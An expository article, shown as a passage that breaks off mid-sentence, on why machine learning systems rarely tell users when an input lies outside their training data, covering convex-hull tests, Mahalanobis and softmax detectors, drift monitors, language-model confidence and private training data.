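# Practical obstacles to telling users when a machine learning system is extrapolating

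## The proposal that models report when they extrapolate

A machine learning model is a mathematical function that developers fit to a finite collection of examples, the training set, and then apply to new cases. It returns an output for any input in the right format, however little it resembles the examples. An extrapolation report is a message attached to a single output, stating that the input lies outside the range of the training set and, ideally, in which respects. Most products in use do not provide these reports.

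Suppose a hospital uses a model to estimate the risk of complications after surgery, and every patient in the training set was between 25 and 60 years old. A doctor enters the record of a 70-year-old man. The screen shows a risk of 12 percent, displayed just as it would be for a 45-year-old, so the doctor can't tell that the training set included no one of the patient's age. With an extrapolation report, she would see the same 12 percent and, beneath it, a line such as "Age 70 is outside the training range of 25 to 60". The estimate might still be right, but she would have a reason to check it.

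A confidence figure next to the estimate would be a poor substitute for a warning that the model is extrapolating. Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* that deep learning models always produce a prediction, possibly a highly confident one, even when the input is unfamiliar or nonsensical. Yousefzadeh and Cao (2022) proposed in *Should Machine Learning Models Report to Us When They Are Clueless?* that regulation require an extrapolation report with every automated decision. Their proposal is easier to judge once it is clear how software could produce such a report.

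### From input to message

Statisticians treat the training set as a sample from a probability distribution, which describes what inputs occur and how often. An input from that distribution is called in-distribution, and an input from a different one is called out-of-distribution, or OOD. Nobody can inspect the distribution, so the software has to work from the sample. It computes a score for how unfamiliar an input is and compares that score with a threshold. In the notation of Yahiaoui and colleagues, the software flags an input x if its score S(x) is greater than the threshold τ. (Some researchers reverse the scale, so that a low score means an unfamiliar input.) For the surgical patient, the score could be the number of years his age falls outside the range 25 to 60, with a threshold of zero. He scores 10, so the software flags the input, which triggers the message.

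Checking each variable against its own range in this way takes little computation, but it misses unfamiliar combinations of familiar values. Ash, Lancaster and Gotwalt (2022), in *A Method for Controlling Extrapolation when Visualizing and Optimizing the Prediction Profiles*, give an example from JMP, the statistics package that their employer sells. JMP includes a tool that lets an analyst move a slider for each variable and watch a model's prediction change. By default, the sliders stop at the smallest and largest values in the training data. Ash and colleagues fitted a linear model of diabetes progression to ten variables, including age, body mass index and several blood measurements, and used the tool to find the settings that gave the highest prediction. Those settings combined a high level of LDL cholesterol with a low level of total cholesterol. No patient could have both results,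 because total cholesterol includes LDL, yet each value was within its slider's limits.

Their remedy follows the same chain, with a better score. For linear models they use leverage, which is

h = xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x,

where X is the table of training data, one row per patient, and x is the new case. Leverage measures how far a case lies from the centre of the training data, and the middle term makes allowance for the way the variables move together: a high LDL value adds little if total cholesterol is high too, and a great deal if it is low. The software computes the leverage of every training case and takes the largest value as its threshold. In the diabetes data that value was 0.18. The impossible patient had a leverage of 8.62, nearly 48 times as much, and the warning appeared.

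For other kinds of model, Ash and colleagues use a related distance, a version of Hotelling's T², and set the threshold at the mean of the training cases' distances plus three standard deviations. The rule is deliberately cautious about flagging cases. In their simulations it caught few mild extrapolations when training data were scarce, which they defend because a pattern in a small sample may be an accident. JMP's *Statistical Details for Extrapolation Control Metrics* (2025) still documents both scores, along with one based on the distance to the nearest training example. So a commercial product already measures extrapolation and tells users about it. But its users are unusual. Unlike a doctor between two patients, they are analysts who explore a model at their own pace, usually with the training data open in the same program.

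A system that flags extrapolation also has to respond to it, and a warning is the mildest response. JMP's tool has a stricter setting that stops the analyst from moving the sliders into the extrapolated region. DataRobot's *Set up humility rules*, the documentation of a commercial platform for running models, describes more options. A customer can write a rule that is triggered when a numeric input falls outside set bounds, which the platform can calculate from the training data, or when a category is not on a given list. The rule can then replace the prediction with a preset value, return an error, or leave the prediction unchanged and record the event. Both rules that DataRobot recommends only record the event, and only one of them checks inputs. That rule covers a single numeric variable, the one with the most influence on the predictions, so in the hospital it would catch the man of 70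 only if that variable happened to be age. Even then, the doctor would see the flag only if someone had programmed her screen to display it, because the platform returns it with the prediction as data for other software to read.

The software can also pass the case to a person. *CHILD* (Ye, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system for medical images, where the unfamiliar input is typically a disease that the model has no category for. The system works on top of a post-hoc detector, which developers add to a finished model without retraining it. As images arrive, the system estimates the boundary between familiar and unfamiliar scores and sends a physician images that fall just on the familiar side, because the worst error is to accept an unknown disease as a known one. The physician sees at most 5 percent of all images. The system stores each diagnosis and adjusts the scores of later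 images that resemble those already diagnosed.

The method helped on four sets of medical images. With the threshold set so that 95 percent of familiar images passed, the share of unfamiliar images that also passed fell from about 73 percent to about 60 percent, so most still went undetected. The experiment favored the method in one respect, because Ye and colleagues used the datasets' existing labels in place of physicians, so the simulated reviewer never disagreed with the labels or got tired.

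In *Generalization Uncertainty in AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a paper from the think tank Paragon Health Institute, Coleman (2026) proposes that software compare a patient's image with a device's training and testing data before the physician uses the device. A physician who learned that the image was an outlier could forgo the device, seek other evidence for its output, or give that output less weight. Coleman would check each patient individually because a training set may include enough people from every demographic group and still contain images that closely resemble one another, so a patient from a well-represented group can still be an outlier. Differences between scanners, or between the technicians who operate them, can also make an image an outlier, and a table of patients' ages and ethnicities would not reveal them. The check does not yet exist, and Coleman wants its adoption to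 be voluntary.

### One input or many

Some organisations that run models already use drift monitors, but these differ from the proposed reports. A drift monitor compares two collections of data, usually a recent batch and a reference set, and tests whether they come from the same distribution. It alerts the operator, who may then re-evaluate the model, retrain it or take it out of service. DataRobot's documentation distinguishes drift, which concerns broad statistical properties over time, from its rules, which are triggered by individual predictions.

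Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, tested drift monitors on chest X-rays from a hospital system in Mississauga, Ontario. They changed the mix of patients step by step and recorded when each monitor detected the change. With batches of 4,000 X-rays, the most sensitive monitor detected a 5 percent increase in patients aged 18 to 35 but needed a 30 percent increase in patients aged 65 and over, and the researchers could not explain why. Sample size mattered as much. When they raised the proportion of men, a monitor with 500 images never detected the change, and one with 4,000 detected it only at a 40 percent increase. A small clinic may need months to collect 4,000 X-rays. This sort of monitor would not help the one patient of 70 at the surgical hospital, because it detects changes across a batch of patients.

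Conversely, a detector that examines one image at a time cannot reveal a rise in the proportion of male patients, because each man's chest X-ray is ordinary on its own. Only a comparison of batches can show that change. An operator who wants to catch both unusual images and shifts in the patient population therefore needs both a single-image detector and a batch comparison.

Research on drift monitors suggests that flags should draw on a model's inputs, not just its outputs. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) compared monitors that examine a model's outputs with monitors that examine features of the images. The researchers changed the mix of scanners behind a set of mammograms and gave each monitor 250 examinations. The output-based monitor detected the change in 25 percent of trials, while nearly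 all the image-based ones detected it in at least 80 percent. A model's predictions can therefore look much the same even when the images have changed.

### The case for compulsory disclosure

Yousefzadeh and Cao want models to report extrapolation for every individual decision. They define it using the convex hull of the training examples, which is the set of all weighted averages of those examples, taken as points in space, with non-negative weights that sum to one. A model interpolates when a new input lies inside the hull and extrapolates when it lies outside. To find the directions in which the model is extrapolating, they project the input onto the hull, which means finding a point of the hull close to it, and then compare the two points variable by variable. If age were the only variable in the surgical model, the hull would be the span from 25 to 60, the projection of the 70-year-old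 man would be 60, and the report would read "age, ten years above".

Yousefzadeh and Cao give an example with more variables, in which an automated system rejects a loan application from a young, highly educated immigrant. The training set may contain immigrants, young people and people with doctorates, but nobody who is all three. They argue that the system should then report the direction and extent of the extrapolation, and that a loan officer could reasonably review the decision. They point out that people in responsible jobs already refer unfamiliar cases to others. A nurse whose patient has features he has never seen before refers the case to a physician, who may refer it to a committee of experts. Automated systems now make some of these decisions without referring unfamiliar cases to anyone.

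An opponent might ask for proof that extrapolation does harm before anyone has to disclose it. The proposal's two proponents reply that laws require governments to publish their spending so that the public can find any that is corrupt, without implying that all of it is. Likewise, they argue, the people concerned should first be told about extrapolation and can then debate whether it was acceptable. For the same reason, they oppose banning extrapolation. Some models cannot avoid it, some extrapolations are sound, and in their view no general rule separates the good from the bad, so people who know the field have to judge.

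The analogy with public spending supports disclosure well, but it gives less support to a second demand, that in vital decisions, such as those about patients unlike any in the training set, the model should also hand the case to human experts. A government can publish its accounts at little cost, and citizens may read or ignore them. Compulsory referral takes up an expert's time whether or not the extrapolation matters, and it treats the flag as a sign of trouble, which the argument from public spending was careful not to do. Cao and Yousefzadeh (2022) seem to have recognized some of this, since the plain-language summary of *Clueless AI* says that the model should report and "possibly" elevate the case. The weaker version, in which disclosure is compulsory but the institution decides whether to refer, is easier to defend.

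Telling users whether a model is extrapolating is useful only if the answer varies from case to case. Cao and Yousefzadeh therefore argue against both researchers who believe that models hardly ever extrapolate and those who believe that they always do. Their measurements on several datasets indicate that models extrapolate some of the time. They also expect transparency to make people more willing to accept models, since physicians may be unwilling to rely on a system that never reports when it is extrapolating. Yousefzadeh and Cao call the added computation negligible, but the paper that makes this claim reports no running times. They drafted a clause for the European Union's AI Act that would make such reporting a legal duty, and returned to the argument in a 2023 article in the journal *Big Data & Society*.

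The proposal's proponents acknowledge that extrapolation is only one part of an explanation, since a model can also make a bad decision about an entirely familiar case. They say the report would give a rejected loan applicant a question to ask the lender: how does her record compare with the records used to build the model?

Several obstacles make it hard for a model to report when it is extrapolating. Researchers disagree about what counts as extrapolation, and the training data may be private, or unknown even to the company that runs the model. Checking every input takes computing time. Detectors raise false alarms, and some ways of building them into a model make it less accurate. Users may ignore a warning or overreact to it, and companies have little commercial reason to display one.

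## What should count as extrapolation

A company that wants its product to tell users when it is extrapolating must first decide which inputs count as extrapolation. The software could flag an input that lies outside the convex hull of the training set, one that is far from the training examples in the model's internal features, one for which the model's uncertainty is high, or one that the model will probably get wrong. All four tests might flag a surgical patient ten years older than anyone in the training set. In harder cases the tests give different results, and each has supporters.

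### Outside the convex hull

The hull test needs no threshold, because an input is either inside the hull or outside it. Yousefzadeh and Cao (2022), in *To what extent should we trust AI models when they extrapolate?*, set the test out as an optimization problem. Given a new input x and training examples x₁, …, xₙ, the software looks for the weights α₁, …, αₙ that

minimise ‖x − (α₁x₁ + … + αₙxₙ)‖, with every αᵢ ≥ 0 and α₁ + … + αₙ = 1.

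The projection of an input x onto the convex hull of the training data is the weighted average of the training points that is closest to x. The distance from x to this projection is zero only if x is in the hull.

In a hypothetical training set of three patients, one is 30 years old with a body mass index (BMI) of 20, one is 60 with a BMI of 20, and one is 60 with a BMI of 35. On a chart of age against BMI, their convex hull is a triangle. A new patient is 36 with a BMI of 33. Both values are within the training ranges, so checking each variable separately would not flag him, but he is outside the triangle because the only heavy patient in the training set is old. The closest point in the hull is a weighted average of the 30-year-old (two thirds) and the heavy 60-year-old (one third), which gives an age of 40 and a BMI of 25. The report would read "BMI 8 above and age 4 below the nearest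 combination in the training data".

The units of measurement don't affect whether this patient is outside the hull, but they do affect the wording of his report. If the hospital recorded age in months, a gap in age would count twelve times as much, and the closest point in the hull would be at an age of almost exactly 36 years and a BMI of 23. The report would then mention only his BMI.

Averaging a male and a female patient gives a value between the two categories, and the same problem arises with any categorical variable. Yousefzadeh and Cao therefore let the analyst require that the closest point belong to a real category.

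They ran the test on three datasets. In the Adult income dataset, taken from a census, 52 percent of the 16,281 test records were considerably outside the hull of the 32,561 training records. For 7 percent of the test records, no training record had the same combination of gender, race, country of origin, marital status and class of employment, so no change in age, schooling or working hours could have brought them inside. In a credit-risk dataset from the scoring company FICO, with 23 financial variables, 54 percent of the test records were outside. The largest dataset, health records of American veterans with HIV, also had 23 variables. About 15 percent of its test records were outside, even with 838,860 training records.

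Yousefzadeh and Cao describe one of the veterans, whom they call Bob, whose distance from the hull was about average for patients outside it. He was 59, with a BMI of 15.6 and a kidney filtration rate of 5, where any value below 60 indicates kidney disease. The closest point of the hull was a composite man of 54 with a BMI of 19.9 and a filtration rate of 88. A doctor would treat the two men very differently, and Yousefzadeh and Cao conclude that a model can only assess Bob using data from less ill patients.

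The geometry does not fully support that conclusion. Bob is outside the hull because no weighted average of the training patients matches him on all 23 variables at once, but the training set may still contain many people with failing kidneys. His distance from the hull, 189, also depends on the units. The calculation used the variables' original scales, so a gap of 123 in platelet count contributed more than his age, weight and kidney function combined. An example from the FICO data has a similar weakness, because the test treated a code for missing information as a quantity. One of the applicant's largest gaps was in the burden of instalment debt, which was −8 percent for her and 12 percent at the closest point. A debt burden cannot be negative, and the dataset uses such numbers to mark missing information.

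In all three datasets, the test records came from the same source as the training records, so a statistician would call them all in-distribution. Yet in two of the datasets, more than half of the test records were outside the hull. Yousefzadeh and Cao acknowledge that an input outside the hull need not be out-of-distribution.

With images, the share outside the hull rises to nearly all new examples. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) starts from a theorem that Bárány and Füredi proved in 1988. Suppose N points are drawn uniformly at random from a ball with d dimensions. As d grows, the chance that a new point lies in the hull of the earlier ones tends to 1 if N is greater than 2^(d/2)/d, and to 0 if N is smaller. For 100 dimensions, that threshold is about 11 trillion examples, and a colour photograph of only 32 by 32 pixels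 has 3,072 dimensions.

Balestriero and colleagues also tested standard image collections, because real photographs do not fill a ball evenly. In one experiment, they ran the hull test on random selections of the 512 numbers that an image classifier uses internally to represent each picture. When they selected 10 numbers, about 90 percent of test images from ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs, were inside the hull of the training images, but when they selected 30, only about 1 percent were. Since these classifiers do well on new images, Balestriero and colleagues concluded that being outside the hull is a poor guide to whether a model's answer will be good, and they called for a better geometric definition of extrapolation. If they are right, a hull-based report would appear for every photograph, and users would learn nothing from it.

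Yousefzadeh and Cao reply that extrapolation was far from negligible in the veterans' data, even with only 23 dimensions and more than a million records. They argue that the number of dimensions is therefore a poor guide and that software should check each input. Their argument works for tables with a few dozen variables, where the test distinguishes between cases. It does not change the result for images, where checking each input would give the same answer nearly every time.

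Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) gave a different reply in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*. He studied networks that classify handwritten digits and small photographs, and that represent each image by 128 numbers in their last internal layer. He used a second network to compress and reconstruct this data, and found that 8 numbers or fewer were enough to preserve the classifiers' accuracy. Nearly all test images were inside the hull in these compressed descriptions, compared with about half when 16 numbers were used. The same image can therefore count as interpolation or extrapolation depending on how an analyst describes it.

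The 16-number description also let him compare images inside the hull with images outside it. Distance from the nearest training example predicted the network's errors far better than hull membership did. The network was usually right about an image just outside the hull if a training example was nearby, but was at risk of error on an image inside the hull if none was. *Everything all at once* (2025), a paper on the health effects of environmental exposures, also points out that the hull can enclose empty space. If a hospital trained a model on children and pensioners, a 40-year-old patient would be inside the hull even though the data included nobody near that age. *An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning* (2024) traces the use of the hull as a model's range of validity back to 1994 and describes a proposal to enlarge it for data with many dimensions. Enlarging the hull reduces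 the number of flags at its edge but leaves the gaps inside it.

### Far from the training data, or merely uncertain

A classifier turns an input into features, which are the numbers in its last internal layer, and then computes one score for each class. Software can look for unfamiliar inputs at either stage.

At the feature stage, the usual measure is the Mahalanobis distance,

D(x) = min over c of (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c),

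where e(x) stands for the features of the input, μ_c for the average features of the training examples in class c, and Σ for the covariance matrix, which records how the features vary together. The formula resembles the one for leverage, with the model's own features in place of the original variables. The software flags an input if it is far from the centre of even the nearest class.

At the scoring stage, the simplest measure of uncertainty is the maximum softmax probability. The softmax function converts the class scores z into probabilities that sum to one:

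p_c = exp(z_c) / Σₖ exp(zₖ).

The software flags an input if the model's highest class probability is too low. If a model scores an image 4 for "cat" and 1 for "dog", the probability of "cat" is 95 percent, and the image passes.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that neither the Mahalanobis distance nor the softmax probability shows whether an input comes from a different distribution. The Mahalanobis distance shows whether the input produces unusual features, and the softmax probability shows whether the model is uncertain about which of its labels applies. In their example, a model that can only tell cats from dogs receives a picture of an airplane. Its two probabilities have to sum to one, so it cannot answer "neither". If the airplane shares a feature that separates cats from dogs, such as a pointed outline, the model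 may call it a cat with 95 percent confidence.

A classifier can be highly confident far from its training data because its class scores are linear in the features, so the gap between the top scores tends to widen as an input moves farther out in a given direction. A gap of 3 between two classes gives a probability of 95 percent, and a gap of 6 gives 99.8 percent. *An Ambiguity Measure for Recognizing the Unknowns in Deep Learning* (Yousefzadeh, 2023) develops a way to identify unknown regions where a model is certain to be highly confident. Its measure combines an input's distance from the hull of each class, computed in the learned features, with the input's distance from the boundaries between classes.

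The Mahalanobis distance can miss unfamiliar inputs that resemble the training data, even if it might catch more obvious ones. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise airplanes, cats and trucks with 95 percent accuracy, then showed it dogs. The network had not needed to learn features that separate dogs from cats, and its features for the two animals largely overlapped. They measured detection with the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input gets a more unusual score than a randomly chosen familiar one. On the dogs, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537, where guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1.

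Uncertainty also rises on familiar inputs. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects but carry one label, and a model may reasonably be uncertain whether to label a photograph of a lamp on a desk "lamp" or "desk". Li and colleagues found that models were much less certain about such photographs than about other ImageNet photographs. When they used uncertainty scores to separate the multi-object photographs from photographs of objects outside the model's categories, the AUROC was only about 0.6.

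To estimate how well any detector could do, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, although a real detector has only the familiar ones to learn from. Even this classifier made mistakes on difficult collections, and they call the remaining error irreducible. It is irreducible only for linear rules, and a more flexible rule might do somewhat better with the same features. The ordinary Mahalanobis distance did much worse than the classifier. Its AUROC improved by more than 10 percentage points on average when the researchers kept only the most useful directions in feature space. But a developer could not have chosen those directions in advance, because the ones that helped with one collection of unfamiliar images made detection worse on others.

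Larger models narrow the gap only slowly. Li and colleagues compared twelve models, up to a very large one trained on images from across the internet. Even with that model, the classifier trained on both kinds of image fell more than 5 percentage points short of perfect on the hardest comparison, and the best practical detector did worse.

Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, independently found the same gap. Across 19 test settings with documents, text and photographs, a classifier trained on examples of the unfamiliar class had an AUROC between 0.87 and 1.00, and no detector without those examples matched it. The size of the gap varied considerably. With office memos as the unfamiliar class, the Mahalanobis distance scored 0.94 and the classifier scored 0.99. With newsgroup posts about Macintosh hardware, the classifier scored 0.88, while the other detectors were all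 close to chance.

Balachandran also gives a reason to distrust some reports of failure. His detector at first scored 0.326 on the memos, worse than guessing, because the memos marked as unfamiliar in the test actually belonged to a class in the model's training set. After he removed them and retrained the model, the same detector scored 0.911.

Some researchers hope to avoid the confusion by measuring only the uncertainty that comes from having too little data, for example by training several models and seeing how far they disagree. Li and colleagues object that this uncertainty shrinks as the training set grows. With unlimited pictures of cats and dogs, the models would agree about everything, including a picture of an airplane, even though the training data would still contain no airplanes. Li and colleagues also tried training the model on sample outliers, which lowers accuracy.

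Li and colleagues assume that a detector should establish whether an input comes from a different distribution. By Bayes' rule, that depends on the ratio p(x | OOD) / p(x), and therefore on what the other distribution is. In their example, familiar inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0 and unfamiliar ones a bell curve centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. An input of −3 is very rare among the familiar inputs, but it is about 3,000 times rarer among the unfamiliar ones, so it almost certainly belongs to the familiar group. A doctor would still want to know that a patient was that extreme. An extrapolation report concerns how closely an input resembles the training data, whatever its origin, so a distance is closer to the right measure than Li and colleagues allow. Their experiment with dogs is still a problem for distance measures, because the distance missed a dog even though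 it is unlike anything in a training set of airplanes, cats and trucks.

### Likely to be wrong

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, would set familiarity aside and judge a monitor by the wrong predictions it catches. They define the scope of a model f as the set of inputs that it answers correctly,

D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)},

where Ω(x) is the true answer. A perfect monitor rejects every input outside the scope and accepts every input inside it.

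They argue, in part, that "out-of-distribution" has no clear boundary. They took a network that classified 94 percent of a set of small photographs correctly and brightened the photographs in steps. Accuracy fell to 80 percent, then 55, then 38. This is covariate shift, in which inputs look different but the model still has a right label for them. Anyone with the labels can count the errors at each step, but nobody can say at which step the photographs leave the training distribution. The boundary is clearer for semantic shift, in which the model has no right label for the new inputs, such as the airplane.

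Guérin and colleagues then asked how much safety a perfect out-of-distribution detector would provide. They simulated one from each image's known origin and tested it on two networks and 27 sets of unfamiliar images. When the unfamiliar images belonged to new classes, the detector caught every error on them, but in most trials it missed more than 7 percent of all errors because the networks also made mistakes on familiar images. It did worse when the unfamiliar images were altered versions of familiar ones.

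The proportion of errors missed depends on the mix of inputs, and in ordinary use it could be much higher. Suppose a model gets 6 percent of familiar images wrong, and one image in a hundred shows something the model has no label for. A perfect extrapolation detector would catch only about one error in seven, so a hospital relying on it to find the model's mistakes would miss most of them.

The proposal is limited in practice because software has no access to the true answer when a new input arrives. Guérin and colleagues present it as a way to grade monitors on labelled test data, and the monitors still use measures such as the Mahalanobis distance and the softmax probability. In their comparison of six monitors, the one that caught the most errors was not the one that caught the most unfamiliar images, so the grading does change which monitor looks best. But labelled test data is scarcest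 for unusual cases. A hospital with no records of patients over 60 cannot measure how often its model is wrong about them.

Suppose the 70-year-old's risk of complications is 12 percent, as the model estimated. By the standard of Guérin and colleagues, a flag on his record is a mistake, because it casts doubt on a correct answer and may lead the hospital to review his case unnecessarily. Yousefzadeh and Cao take the opposite view. They write that a human expert should learn that a model extrapolated about Bob, whether the model was right or wrong.

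Yousefzadeh and Cao have the better argument when the aim is to notify the people concerned. The doctor reads the report before anyone knows how the operation will go, and the report's information about the evidence behind the estimate is true however the patient fares. A rejected loan applicant may likewise want to challenge the basis of the decision, even if the lender's prediction about her would have come true.

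The argument is weaker for trivial differences. A slightly overexposed photograph is also unfamiliar, but a notice gives the user nothing to act on if the developer has tested the model on thousands of similar photographs and found no loss of accuracy. The patient and the loan applicant should be told because nobody has tested the model on people like them. If a component blocks answers or sends them to an expert instead of just notifying the user, it makes sense to judge it by the errors it prevents.

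### Models trained on very broad text

Language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn from so much text that it is hard to say what lies outside it. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, avoided this problem by training a small model from scratch on simple children's stories without spelling mistakes, so that any typo was certain to be new to it. They then used a second network to identify the distinct concepts active inside the model, and counted them. The count rose by nearly 30 percent when every word contained a typo.

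Llama 3.1 8B is a publicly available model trained on a broad range of text. Its accuracy on a set of exam questions fell from 67 to 51 percent when 5 percent of the words contained a typo. Text on the web is full of typos, so it would be odd to call the misspelled questions "outside the training data", even though the model did much worse on them.

Developers also train language models in several stages, each with its own data. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models* that an input can be familiar from one stage and unfamiliar from another. A model may have seen a lot of code in its first stage but never have trained on instructions in the format a programmer uses. It then has the knowledge but fails to follow the instruction, and telling the programmer that the request was "outside the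 training data" would not show whether the model lacked knowledge of the code or practice with the format. Familiarity is also hard to define for models that handle both pictures and text. *OODBench* (2026) argues that their training data has no fixed list of categories, so a test built from "new" categories is ill-defined.

A model's confidence is much easier to obtain than a measure of extrapolation. A developer can ask the model how likely its answer is to be correct, or read off the probabilities it assigned to its words, without consulting any training data. So products offer signs of confidence instead of extrapolation reports. But a model can be unsure about something familiar, such as whether a fair coin will land heads, and sure about something that was absent from its training data. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026), which tested how well language models recognise people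 and projects, found that some models never indicated a lack of knowledge and always produced a confident-looking biography.

Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, looked for the source of stated confidence in the training data, using models whose data is public. For each question, they retrieved ten training texts that resembled the question and answer, and ten that resembled the request for a confidence figure. They then estimated which group had more influence on the figure the model gave. In a model with 13 billion parameters, the question-and-answer texts had more influence in only 78 comparisons for every 100 in which the confidence-request texts did. In a smaller model of the same family, the ratio was 142 to 100. These estimates are noisy, and Xia and colleagues rely on them only in aggregate. Still,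 the results suggest that a model can learn to sound confident from texts unrelated to the question.

Stated confidence can be a good guide to whether an answer is correct. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) tested models from two families on 100 trivia questions, and their stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with AUROCs of 0.96 and 0.94. Asking for the confidence figure in equivalent words moved it across a cut-off of 0.8 for 4 to 9 percent of answers. Other models do far worse. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), average stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points higher than accuracy. Even when stated confidence predicts errors well, a user cannot learn from it whether the model was trained on text about the subject.

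Something closer to familiarity may exist inside the models. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) identified internal signals in a small language model that distinguish familiar subjects, such as the Galapagos Islands, from unfamiliar ones, such as an invented plant called the Glibberthorn. The researchers classed subjects as familiar or unfamiliar by how accurately the model answered questions about them, so this measure of familiarity still depends on a measure of error. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) warns that a product that used such a signal to decide when not to answer would more often refuse questions about little-known people and places.

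## Comparing an input with training data that is private or unknown

A hospital that buys a risk model may receive only the software, with none of the patient records used to train it. One could argue from such cases that many products cannot report extrapolation at all, because software needs a reference for what is familiar to identify an input as unfamiliar, and the firm that deploys a model often has no access to the training data.

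Software needs a reference to compare an input with, but that reference need not be the training set itself. It can be a summary that the developer computed before selling the model, the traces that training left in the model's weights, or a range of inputs declared in advance. Each of these substitutes loses some of the information in the original records.

### How firms lose access

Begon and Geurts (2021), in *Sample-free white-box out-of-distribution detection for deep learning*, list several reasons why the training data may be unavailable by the time someone decides to check inputs. The data may be personal or too large to distribute, the company may not want competitors to have it, or someone may have lost or deleted it. They describe releasing models without input checks as standard practice, but they give no figures for how often the data is unavailable. Many firms do have their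 training data, such as a bank that trains a credit model on its own customers and can compare each new applicant with them.

Privacy restricts what a report can show as well as what data the software can consult. Yousefzadeh and Cao warn that showing a patient the training cases closest to his own may not be proper or legal, because it could expose other patients. In a small town, "man of 60, diabetic, kidney removed" may be enough to identify a neighbour. Yousefzadeh and Cao would let a physician who is authorised to read the records see those cases, but would tell the patient only that the model extrapolated and in which respects, such as age and BMI.

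Trade secrecy is common in chemistry, where companies use models to predict whether a substance is toxic. The OECD's *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework* (2023), a guide for regulators who assess these predictions, notes that the original studies behind a model are rarely available and that confidentiality sometimes makes them impossible to obtain. The regulator then has to decide how little information is acceptable.

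Firms that rent a model through an online interface have the least to work with, because they can see neither the training data nor the weights. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores 13 developers of large general-purpose models on 100 indicators of openness. According to the accompanying paper, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about. Part of the fall may be due to changes in the index, which added companies and made several indicators stricter that year.

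Unless the data is lost, the developer could run the comparison on its own computers and return only the message, but the hospital would then have to send it the new patient's record. The developer could instead prepare a substitute for the data and deliver that with the model.

### Substitutes for the records

Yousefzadeh and Cao suggest approximating the convex hull of a protected training set with a different set of points. Algorithms for this guarantee a limit on how far the approximate hull can be from the true one. If that limit were two years of age, the surgical hospital's software would still flag a man of 70, but it might miss a woman of 61. The corners of a convex hull are always real training examples, and unusual ones, such as the oldest patient or the heaviest, so an approximation that kept some of them would reveal the records that are easiest to recognise. The developer can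 avoid this by using invented points, but then a physician can no longer look up the real patients who most resemble hers.

Averages reveal much less about individuals. The Mahalanobis distance needs only the average features of each class and one covariance matrix, which a developer can compute once and ship with the model. But like the hull, this distance can miss a gap in the middle of the data, because it relies only on a centre and a spread. If half the training patients were 10 years old and half were 70, a new patient of 40 would be at a distance of zero, and every training patient would be at a distance of one.

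If the developer supplies no summary, a firm that can read the model's internal features can build one from its own data. Barkley and Culbertson (2026), in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, fitted a single centre and covariance matrix to unlabelled data. Across 59 pairings of a pretrained model with a vision or language task, the features allowed accurate out-of-distribution detection without retraining. The choice of detector mattered less with larger models. *Prototype Fusion* (2026) uses a small labelled sample to compute class averages at several layers of a network. *ReMaD* (2026) collects statistics from the user's own task and can work even when the pretrained model has learned nothing about that task.

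These methods treat an input as familiar if it resembles the user's own sample, even if it is unlike the training data. Suppose a developer trained a model on nobody over 60, and a hospital using it has patients up to 90 years old. Software that compares new patients with a summary of the hospital's records will not flag a man of 70. *Prototype Fusion* avoids the problem by assuming that the sample comes from the same distribution as the training data, but a firm that has never seen the training data cannot check this.

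Begon and Geurts asked what a firm can do with the network and no data at all. Some of their indicators rely on the fact that training pushes a network towards confident answers on familiar inputs. One of these is the angle between an input's features u and the weights w of the class that the network predicts:

1 − w·u / (‖w‖ ‖u‖).

Some indicators of unfamiliar inputs use batch normalisation, a step in many image networks that rescales each internal signal using a mean and standard deviation recorded during training. Every copy of such a network therefore contains a crude summary of its training data. After rescaling, the signals from a familiar image should have a mean of about 0 and a standard deviation of about 1. A large departure from these values suggests that the image is unfamiliar.

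Begon and Geurts tested the indicators on a network trained to sort small photographs into ten classes. The check on average signals separated random noise from familiar photographs perfectly. On photographs from another collection, Tiny ImageNet, its AUROC was 0.34, worse than guessing, while the angle's was 0.88. The most dependable score was a sum of most of the indicators, with AUROCs from 0.89 to 0.98 across six unfamiliar collections. On the hardest of the six, a classifier trained on both familiar and unfamiliar examples did only slightly better, at 0.91.

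That is a good result for a method that uses no data, but a firm would have trouble using it. In one network, the middle half of the summed scores ran from −153 to −123 for familiar photographs and from −121 to −79 for Tiny ImageNet photographs. A firm could not have worked out from the weights alone that the cut-off belonged around −122. Begon and Geurts advise firms to collect and label a few inputs once the model is in use. New classes that closely resembled the old ones remained hard to detect. A user also gets no explanation from the score, because it combines thousands of internal signals and cannot be traced back to a variable such as age.

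A developer who still has the records can instead train a second model just to estimate extrapolation risk. Munson and Kegelmeyer (2012), in *Estimating Extrapolation Risk in Supervised Machine Learning*, built on a method that the statistician Giles Hooker proposed in 2004. The developer puts all the training records in one class, scatters artificial background points evenly over the space of possible inputs, and puts those in another. Decision trees then learn to tell the two classes apart. The risk for an input x is

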